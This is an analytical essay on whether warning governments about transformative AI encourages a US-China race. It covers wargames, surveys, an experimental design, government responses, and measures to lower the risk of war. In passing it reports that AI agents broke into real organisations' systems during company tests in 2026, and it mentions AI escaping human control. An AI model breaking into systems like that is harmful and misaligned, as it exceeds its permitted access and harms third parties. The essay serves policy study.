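These lessons come from the memories of the game's three lead facilitators. An independent expert interviewed them in a structured way, which is better than informal recollection, but their account does not give the number of games behind words such as "often". The facilitators may also overestimate how often players went to war, because dramatic endings are easier to remember than crises that fade away.

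The facilitators also changed their minds over time. They became much more worried about a race, especially about direct military conflict, and more willing to accept China winning, particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. As their concern about AI grew, so did their interest in an agreement between the rivals. Three people who chose to spend years running the game are hardly typical, but they are another example of people who take AI seriously without wanting to race.

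### Public attitudes to risk

Surveys can reach many more people than exercises. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. The researchers asked about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more likely to support its military use. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw AI as risky were also more likely to support its military use. Respondents were most uneasy about lethal force without human control.

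One explanation is that people who consider AI dangerous want their own country's armed forces to have it before an enemy does. If so, warnings about danger could increase support for a race. Another is that people who think AI is powerful expect both great benefits and great risks, and their belief in its power leads them to support military use. This would resemble the case in the RAND race game where the prize and the danger both seem greater, and accelerating is still the better choice.

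The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers measured people's existing views of AI and did not try to change them. Respondents who follow military affairs closely might both know more about AI's risks and be more comfortable with new weapons. Supporting military AI is also different from supporting a race to AGI or an attack on a rival, and the public's views may differ from those of officials.

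A survey experiment could test the effect of a message more directly. Researchers would randomly assign groups of people to read different descriptions of AI, then ask them all the same questions about racing, cooperation and force. If the groups were large enough, a difference in their average answers would be due to the descriptions. This would show how a message affects opinions immediately after people read it, but not whether the effect lasts until a crisis or survives a week of argument among officials.

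### Why the exercises cannot isolate the effect of a briefing

The players in Two Moonshots held most of their beliefs before the exercise began. A retired officer who has spent decades preparing for conflict with China, for example, may be more inclined than an AI safety researcher to expect a decisive Chinese advantage and to favour a tough response. The belief and the recommendation would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. Players may also choose a response first and then adopt the view of AI that justifies it.

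RAND's choice of players makes this harder to rule out. RAND invited officials to Robot Insurgency partly because they worked on AI policy or were interested in it, and took recommendations from people it had already invited. These players may resemble the officials who would handle a real AI crisis, but many probably already had a view about how important AI is. A briefing might affect a president more if they had hardly considered the question.

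The scenarios also give players the alarming information. Everyone in Two Moonshots learns that China is trying to reach AGI within a year, so no comparison group faces a similar crisis without knowing this. The exercise can show how people disagree after hearing the news, but not how they would have acted if an adviser had said nothing about AGI.

This is a reasonable choice for RAND's purposes, since Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND has long used the Day After method to develop ideas. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a scenario about a conflict with Iran that went through six versions between January and June 1995, each meant to refine the concepts. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs. Such changes can improve the discussion, but they make it harder to compare different groups' decisions.

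Players also do not face the real consequences of recommending, for example, a strike on a data centre. This may make some bolder than real officials, although others may be more cautious because their colleagues are watching. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames are more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences within the game. It also points out that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, especially when it runs only once or twice. Two Moonshots is valuable in this way because it shows how ideas about first-mover advantage enter policy arguments.

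### A better test

Researchers could test premise 3 by giving every group of players the same crisis and randomly assigning each group one of three briefings. The briefings would be similar in length and presented by the same person.

| Briefing | Content |
|---|---|
| Narrow | AI's effects on fraud, cybersecurity and jobs, with nothing about transformative AI |
| Calibrated | How AI might change the balance of power, with the evidence, the doubts, the limits of its power and the dangers to all countries |
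| Alarming | The same possible effects and dangers, described as urgent and nearly certain |

The narrow briefing stands in for not telling officials how transformative AI may be. Comparing it with the calibrated briefing would show the effect of telling them. Comparing the calibrated and alarming briefings would show the effect of leaving out the doubts and adding urgency. Researchers could add another version that described AI's power but not its dangers, to test Karnofsky's claim about what happens when only that part of the message gets through.

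All the groups would then face the same ambiguous crisis, such as news that China is building an unusually large group of data centres for an unknown purpose. Before any discussion, each player would privately estimate how likely AI is to give one country a lasting advantage and how likely it is to cause a disaster for everyone. They would also choose from a list of responses, including talks, more funding for AI, weaker safety requirements, sabotage and a military strike. The estimates would show whether the briefing had changed players' beliefs, and the choices would show whether it had changed what they wanted to do. Each group would then discuss the crisis and make a joint recommendation.

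In the second turn, every group could learn that an American company claimed to have reached AGI. Players given the narrow briefing would have to think about the idea for the first time during a crisis. If they reacted more aggressively than players given the calibrated briefing, leaving the idea out of their briefing would have made the crisis more dangerous.

Such a study would need many more sessions than the six runs of Two Moonshots. Suppose 30% of players given the narrow briefing supported faster but somewhat less safe development, compared with 50% of those given the calibrated one. Researchers would need about 93 independent answers for each briefing to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Players could give these answers privately before the discussion.

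Answers given after the discussion would not be independent, because members of a group influence each other. Statisticians measure how similar answers are within groups with the intraclass correlation. If this were 0.2 and each group had 12 players, the number of answers needed would increase by a factor of:

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2

That means about 298 players, or 25 groups, for each briefing. Three briefings would need 75 groups and 900 players. This seems ambitious but not unrealistic, since RAND completed 52 runs in about a year, although it divided them among nine scenarios. If the calibrated briefing raised support only to 40%, researchers would need nearly four times as many players.

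War on the Rocks notes that human players' backgrounds vary too much for any experiment to control fully. With enough groups, random assignment would spread these differences fairly evenly among the briefings. Recruiting senior people would still be difficult, though at least some legislators are willing to play. Members of two US House committees took part in an exercise on 21 July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, but it was about cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan and did not test beliefs about transformative AI. Researchers could also recruit outside the United States. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the 2025 exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

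The CSIS exercise used an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, to play China. An AI opponent would make it easier to run many sessions, but it can reason inconsistently and act differently after small changes to its instructions. For this experiment, researchers would do better to write China's moves in advance, so every group faced the same opponent.

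The alarming briefing would create an ethical problem because, if the argument for silence is right, exaggerating AI's power to serving officials could encourage the conduct the researchers want to prevent. The researchers could reduce this risk by giving that briefing only to former officials and correcting the exaggerations immediately afterwards, although some players might remember the warning better than the correction.

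## How governments have responded to warnings about advanced AI

Until researchers run an experiment like that, the best test of premise 3 is how governments have behaved since experts began warning them about advanced AI. Some have tried to outpace their rivals, others have opened talks or asked companies to be more careful, and the United States has done all of these at once. Only the competitive responses support the argument for silence, and only if warnings about AI's power helped cause them.

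The Trump administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" or "SI" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026). An American official who uses the term may mean a chatbot or a drone, so the term alone is poor evidence that anyone in government expects machines to surpass humans.

### Efforts to stay ahead of China

In one of the clearest competitive responses, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in November 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission had accepted a bold claim about AI's power and recommended a race, as premises 2 and 3 predict. But Congress created the commission to study how economic ties with China affect American security, so its members were likely to see a new technology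 as a contest with China. The commission only advises Congress, which does not seem to have funded the programme.

Export controls have had much more effect. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The month before, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said in a speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a critic of the controls, says he listed microelectronics and quantum information systems alongside AI. It also says officials have justified the controls mainly by pointing to military uses, such as supercomputers that could model weapons. A government could have all these reasons for the controls without expecting AGI.

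The essay nevertheless argues that warnings about AI shaped the policy. It traces the policy partly to researchers who worried about the misuse of AI in general and saw control over computing hardware as a way to prevent it. An influential 2018 report, which Clark helped write, treated hardware as a key factor. In 2021 and 2022, according to the essay, the concern narrowed to the possibility that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, then took the idea into the White House and the Commerce Department. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, was one of CSET's main donors.

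If this account is right, people who feared an AI race helped to start one, much as in Karnofsky's story about the friend. But the account is one critic's interpretation of other people's motives. The United States had been restricting Chinese technology companies for years before 2022, and a government that wanted the largest possible lead in chips had a reason to act even if no one had told it about AGI. The warnings may have mainly affected how the government acted, by leading officials to target chips.

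The Trump administration tightened the controls further on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department placed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Chinese models were dangerous because attackers were using them, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay in the lead. His argument shows that an official who sees the danger mainly in a rival's AI can use a warning to argue for racing.

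Trump has rejected calls to slow down. In September 2026, while several AI executives were urging caution, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Two months later he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Taken literally, this means he believes SI would give the winner a decisive advantage. It may also be a slogan about an industry he wants his country to dominate, as another of his remarks suggests. Asked about regulation, he said he was open to it, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

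Analysts outside government have gone further than officials. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if AGI is imminent or already exists, without taking a position on whether it will arrive. His recommendations include an exercise to test when and how the country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends creating diplomatic channels with China and putting AGI on their agenda.

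Stokes made these recommendations without exaggerating what AGI could do. He wrote that building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength and influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He considered five ways AGI could shift power, and looked for limits to each: economic growth, control of information, new weapons, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval at home. Even with these doubts, he wanted the government to study intervention, so calm analysis can still lead to talk of force. He also wanted the government to track the inputs to AGI more closely, which could make a mistaken attack less likely.

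### Talks and safeguards

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials thought the talks might help Washington by revealing China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their reasoning was partly competitive, but talks that both sides enter for selfish reasons could still reduce the danger of war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government is less likely to attack on suspicion when it can see what its rival is doing.

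The two governments held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two countries announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting of what it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

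In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave the date of the next meeting as 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it took place. They may have postponed it, or met without saying so.

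A trade dispute may have interfered with the AI meeting. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). No public record links the tariffs to the meeting. But the two governments conduct their AI talks within their trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks even if both sides still feared the same dangers from AI.

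On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again, this time in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is the most direct response so far to the fear that AI could start or widen a war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no particular limits on weapons. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation, or how anyone would check compliance.

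The agreement also does not limit the AI race. It concerns how armed forces use AI, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". Xi had accepted a narrower version in 2024, when he and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and competition over chips continued afterwards. Either promise would do little to reassure a leader who feared that a rival would soon gain a decisive advantage.

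The American government has relied on voluntary measures at home. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Trump later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He seems to think AI carries some danger, but not enough to justify slowing down.

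Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved further towards a protective response. He hopes to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet. He found it hard to believe how much weight the subject had gained in his four months in office. This is an unusually direct account of a leader changing his mind, and the change led him to seek a pact. However, Britain is not close to winning a race to AGI, so its leaders have less reason to want such a race. One person familiar with the plan called it a potential victory for "middle powers".

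### What campaigners report from their briefings

Campaigners who brief politicians about catastrophic risks can describe what happens right after a warning, which official announcements rarely reveal. ControlAI, a British group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published some of the fullest accounts. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of its meetings, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024. About a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She found that very few were up to date on AI or its risks.

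By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign, supporting a statement that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls on the government to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. These politicians heard that AI could become extremely powerful and asked for restrictions on it, a very different reaction from the one in Karnofsky's story.

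The figures are weaker evidence of how a typical politician reacts. ControlAI is reporting on its own work and has an interest in showing that its briefings succeed. Politicians who agree to a meeting may already be worried, and those who leave wanting Britain to build superintelligence first would not sign a statement against it. Signatures also do not measure how strongly anyone holds a view. An independent researcher could learn more by interviewing everyone who attended, including those who declined to sign, and asking whether the briefing changed their opinion of China or military spending.

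The listeners' jobs also matter, because a backbench member of parliament does not command an army or run an intelligence service, and risks little by supporting regulation. ControlAI's record is therefore encouraging evidence about legislators, but the argument for silence is about presidents, defence ministers and their staff.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, which also describes the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. The AI Futures Project has since called for a verified slowdown by both countries that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

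We know from the public record that Vance read *AI 2027*, a detailed and alarming account of the AI race, and that his government went on competing with China and later opened talks with it. We can't tell from that record whether the report influenced either policy.

In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. She asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed, and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She took a warning about extreme power and loss of control as a reason to stop, though she may already have held this view and speaks only for herself.

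### How China's leaders describe AGI

A race needs at least two competitors, so premise 2 also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. They have mentioned AGI briefly in official texts. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a language model that handles many tasks. An American analyst who chooses the first translation will conclude that China has joined the race to AGI, while the second suggests an ordinary industrial policy.

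At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi stressed practical applications but also said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. This fits the conclusion of CNAS, which considers four interpretations of China's aims and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. In CNAS's view, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

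Chinese officials have since spoken mostly about control and cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words. At the New York dinner where Bessent described the new talks, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation their main theme and manage their differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

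Chinese officials speak more harshly about American chip policy. On 1 December 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson listed the new American rules on chips and remote computing among measures that had damaged relations since late 2025, and called the rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development. The Hong Kong journalist 蕭 reported the remarks in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The spokesperson complained about unfair treatment of Chinese industry and did not claim that China was about to lose a decisive contest. This is what one would expect from a government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

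Chinese leaders may not say publicly what they think. A country that is behind in chips has good reason to ask for cooperation and play down its ambitions. The Cairo Review essay says that officials in Beijing certainly know of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through what it implies. If so, they could learn from American actions such as export controls, which show how much Washington values a lead in AI and may convince them more effectively than any briefing. The essay warns that if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

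When advisers in Washington say publicly that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, Chinese officials can read it as a statement of American aims.

### What else could explain these responses

Every response described so far has at least one plausible cause besides a warning about AGI.

| Response | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Chip controls from October 2022 | Long-standing rivalry over technology; fear of Chinese military uses of ordinary AI |
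| Call for an AGI programme, November 2024 | The commission's task of studying China as a security problem |
| AI talks from May 2026 | Efforts to preserve a trade truce; the wish to learn about China's progress |
| Tighter chip controls, November 2026 | Spying allegations connected with the chip company Nvidia, which Reuters has not confirmed; cyberattacks that used Chinese models |
| Burnham's proposed pact | Britain's turn to lead the G20; hopes of repeating Gordon Brown's role in the 2008 financial crisis |

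In summer 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These attacks gave officials a reason to take AI seriously that did not depend on anyone's forecast. They may have helped bring about the incident channel for emergencies of this kind, announced in September. But they cannot explain the chip controls of 2022 or the commission's proposal of 2024, and the Beijing summit in May also came before the disclosures.

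Trade could explain more of the timing. In late 2024, China announced a ban on exporting several minerals used in chips and weapons to the United States, which observers widely saw as retaliation for American chip controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the two countries agreed a truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Both governments therefore had reasons to meet often in 2026 and to find something to agree on. VOA reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, for the fourth time in the year. An agreement on AI requires smaller concessions than one on tariffs, particularly if it is unwritten.

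The companies that warn about AI also compete to sell it. The Cairo Review essay points out that Anthropic urged the White House in March 2025 to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. A firm may sincerely believe that such controls make the world safer, but it would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Commercial pressure can also work against confrontation. The essay lists Nvidia, AMD and several equipment makers among the companies that the controls have damaged. Officials who hear from all of these companies get advice about AGI that is mixed with commercial interests.

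Some government responses are stronger evidence than others of what officials believe about AGI. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that officials expect AGI to decide the balance of power. Strict chip controls might be 95% likely if officials do expect this, but 80% likely even if they do not, because of the existing rivalry. Seeing the controls should therefore raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 54%. A crash programme to build AGI might be 20% likely if officials expect AGI to be decisive and 2% likely otherwise, so seeing one should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but on any reasonable figures, a policy that makes sense without AGI is weak evidence that officials expect AGI to be decisive.

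Talks about AI are also weak evidence that either leader fears losing control of it, because a year of trade diplomacy would probably include such talks anyway. It would be much stronger evidence if the two governments let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres, since neither would accept that intrusion just to preserve a trade truce.

Evidence that leaders believed advanced AI could be transformative would not show that their advisers had persuaded them. To trace the effect of a briefing, historians would need records like those that survive from the atomic bomb project, such as notes of what Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt and the order that followed. Governments may hold similar records about AI but are unlikely to release them for decades.

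### From words to force

Officials have said more about AI than they have done about it. They often talk about winning the AI race, but this commits them to nothing. Export controls show a more serious commitment, because they deprive American companies of sales and invite retaliation. Public spending would be stronger evidence of commitment, but the largest known investments in frontier AI come from companies that expect to make a profit, and the national AGI programme has not gone beyond a proposal.

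Military planning has begun to include AGI. A defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include studying technologies that might lead to AGI and what adversaries are doing with them. The aim was to prepare policy, and studying a rival's programme is very different from planning to attack it. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. This is a build-up of weapons that armies already use, and it would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

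Stokes has come closest to linking AGI with force by calling for preparations for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. In the full CNAS report, he included preventive strikes, carried out before China had AGI. He added that American agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, replied that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

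The government has not said it agrees with Stokes. Even if it studied such an attack, it might decide against one, as it did after the debate over preventive war with the Soviet Union.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that data centres have become military targets, and it may make later attacks on them easier to imagine. But Iran was already fighting when it struck, as were most states that have attacked nuclear facilities, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from developing AGI.

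There is no publicly documented case of a state using force or ordering preparations for an attack because it believed in AGI. This is fairly good evidence that no government has openly attacked a rival's AI programme for that reason, because such a strike would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, which a government could disguise as an ordinary cyberattack or equipment failure, and against secret contingency plans. For example, the public might not hear about it if the Pentagon ran the exercise that CNAS recommends.

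## What informed governments can do to prepare and to lower the risk of war

Premise 4 is that the harm of informing leaders outweighs the good that informed governments could do. To test it, we need to know what informed governments could do that uninformed ones could not.

Some useful measures don't depend on leaders believing that AI will be transformative. A minister who thinks of AI as a better search engine might still pay for stronger cyber defences after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. An adviser could recommend those defences without mentioning AGI, so they should not count as a benefit of informing leaders. The benefit comes from measures that uninformed leaders would reject, delay or underfund.

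### Preparing for powerful AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow, or "pace", automated AI research. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed their case. It found some evidence that the companies are getting closer to automating their research, but conflicting evidence on whether this is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that progress has sped up with its latest models, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had measured no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

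A government could judge such disputes better if it measured progress itself. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. It also wants the government to work out which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. Leaders would have little reason to set such a threshold if they had never considered that AI might design its own successors.

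Governments also need to judge whether what developers tell them is accurate. Developers have the best evidence of what their systems can do and the most to gain from exaggerating or hiding those capabilities. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as developers have more to lose from openness. They want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing fails.

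Leaders now hear very different accounts of AI. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said decision-makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". If careful advisers say nothing, leaders will still hear both claims, with less help in judging them.

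Governments have reason to plan for an AI crisis even without a confident forecast of one. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd want officials to be ready for an AI crisis this decade whether or not they expect one. A calibrated briefing is enough for this, since a leader only has to accept that a crisis is possible.

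But planners must decide what the worst case is. If they assume it is China reaching AGI first, they may write plans for sabotage, whereas if they assume it is AI escaping control, they will need China's help. Staff who rehearse only the first case could come to expect it. Egan and her co-authors recommend contingency plans for a range of AI risks, regular exercises with companies, and reviews after each incident. They also warn against overreaction, noting that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back by decades.

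Economic preparation has received less detailed attention. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries which cope better with the costs of AI accidents could gain a lasting competitive edge, and suggests ways for individuals, firms and governments to become more resilient. A finance ministry could decide in advance how to pay for unemployment benefits if AI replaced many office workers and income tax receipts fell. An adviser who spoke only about jobs could recommend this too, but might lead the ministry to plan for trouble in a few occupations when it should plan for trouble in most of them.

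The armed forces may need the earliest warning. Pruet and his co-authors imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, while the United States would still be introducing submarines designed to carry nuclear weapons for decades. This is an illustration, and Fearon's doubts about finding every submarine at once still apply. But a government that took the possibility seriously could start to diversify its deterrent before it felt vulnerable and perhaps tempted to strike first.

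### Making an attack less useful

One of the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework is whether force would work, and dispersing and hardening data centres makes that less likely. Mazarr suggests hiding and spreading out parts of the AI industry, defending them against physical and cyber attack, and building spare capacity.

Suppose a government would gain 50 by stopping a rival's AI project and lose 20 by attacking it, whether or not the attack succeeded. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%. If the project depends on one site that the attacker has a 70% chance of destroying, an attack is worthwhile. If the project could continue at any one of four such sites, and the attacker's chances at each were independent, the chance of destroying all four would be only 24%, so an attack would not be worthwhile.

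In practice, the chances would not be independent. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, warns that other industries depend on models built by only a few companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to the software built on it. An attacker who found a flaw shared by all four sites would not have to destroy them one by one.

Hardening may also look like preparation to dominate, because a country has reason to protect its data centres whether it plans to use AGI peacefully or to subjugate its rivals. It would also weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on. The construction period could be especially dangerous, because a rival whose attack has a 70% chance of success now and a 24% chance in two years has a reason to attack now. Concealed sites make agreements harder to verify, so a government that wants to reassure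 its rivals would do better to strengthen sites they already know about than to hide new ones.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with the means to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open, whoever reaches AGI first. Resilience makes an attack on the United States less likely to work. Countermeasures reduce the loss that American leaders expect if a rival gets ahead, which makes those leaders less likely to attack and gives them less reason to race.

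However, the countermeasures might have to be very effective. In the earlier worked example, with a war cost of 0.2, waiting can be the better choice only if countermeasures keep the leader's chance of winning a later war above about 0.42, compared with 0.5 today.

Rideout's main weakness is that nobody knows which weapons its countermeasures would have to stop. Some countermeasures, such as tools for breaking into a rival's military networks, could also be used to attack, so the rival might believe the plan was meant to defeat it rather than to survive its AGI.

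### Making promises that rivals can believe

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States could make this official doctrine, be more open about its military posture, and cooperate with China against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. These steps could make conflict seem less inevitable. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A leader would also be most tempted to break the promise when a rival seemed about to gain a decisive lead, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

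Mazarr's account of the danger may reassure leaders more than the promise does. He expects powerful AI to cause a series of separate emergencies, such as a criminal group attacking infrastructure or an AI system causing harm on its own. Bombing China's data centres would not solve most of these, so a leader who heard this account would have less reason to respond to every danger from AI by confronting China. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. If both countries did this and each overestimated the other, they could end up in a race while trying only to stay level.

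Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a harder promise believable, namely that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. This is the most severe form of the commitment problem. A penalty that would deter a government today may seem trivial once AI has made its country far richer and stronger, and sincere leaders may change their minds or lose power to more aggressive ones.

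Spending money to show good faith would not solve the first part of the problem, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Such a government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it can dominate. A credible penalty must apply only if the government breaks its promise, and must be larger than what it would gain by breaking it.

One of Patell and Guest's speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its commitments. A country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack its rival at the same time. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today. More modest steps include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first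 strike and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

Signals of peaceful intent can reassure a rival only so much, because a government that sends them sincerely may later turn aggressive. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks if the chance of being subjugated is greater than its losses from war divided by its losses from subjugation. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjugation, it attacks when it puts the chance above 20%. A government that seems sincere but has a one in four chance of turning aggressive would therefore fail to reassure it.

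Uncertainty about AI can make it easier to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would gain that advantage if so, and a 70% chance that it would then use the advantage to subjugate others. Together these imply about a 25% chance of subjugation, which is enough for the rival to attack. If American promises reduce the third probability to 50%, the chance of subjugation falls to 18% and the rival waits. But if alarming advice has convinced the rival's leaders that the first two probabilities are 100%, the same promises only reduce the chance of subjugation to 50%, and the rival still attacks. Promises of restraint are therefore more likely to prevent an attack where leaders have heard a calibrated account of AI.

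Some assurances could themselves cause alarm. Patell and Guest suggest more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, but warn that rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

### Crisis channels and verified agreements

A crisis channel allows a government to explain an incident before its rival retaliates. If a foreign government traced an attack like the 2026 break-ins to American servers, for example, it might mistake the attack for an American operation. Egan and colleagues want the United States to discuss incident response even with its adversaries, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up a channel.

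Such a channel mainly reduces the risk of war by miscalculation. It can show that an attack was accidental, but it does not remove the fear of a real shift in power. It also requires some trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to deny it.

A verified agreement could reduce the expected shift in power by limiting the most dangerous research in both countries. It would also reduce the risk that one country attacks on suspicion alone, as can happen in Debs and Monteiro's model. IFP proposes that CAISI and the AI industry jointly develop ways to verify how companies use their chips, and build a data centre to test these methods. It also wants Washington to use its talks with China to prepare for verification.

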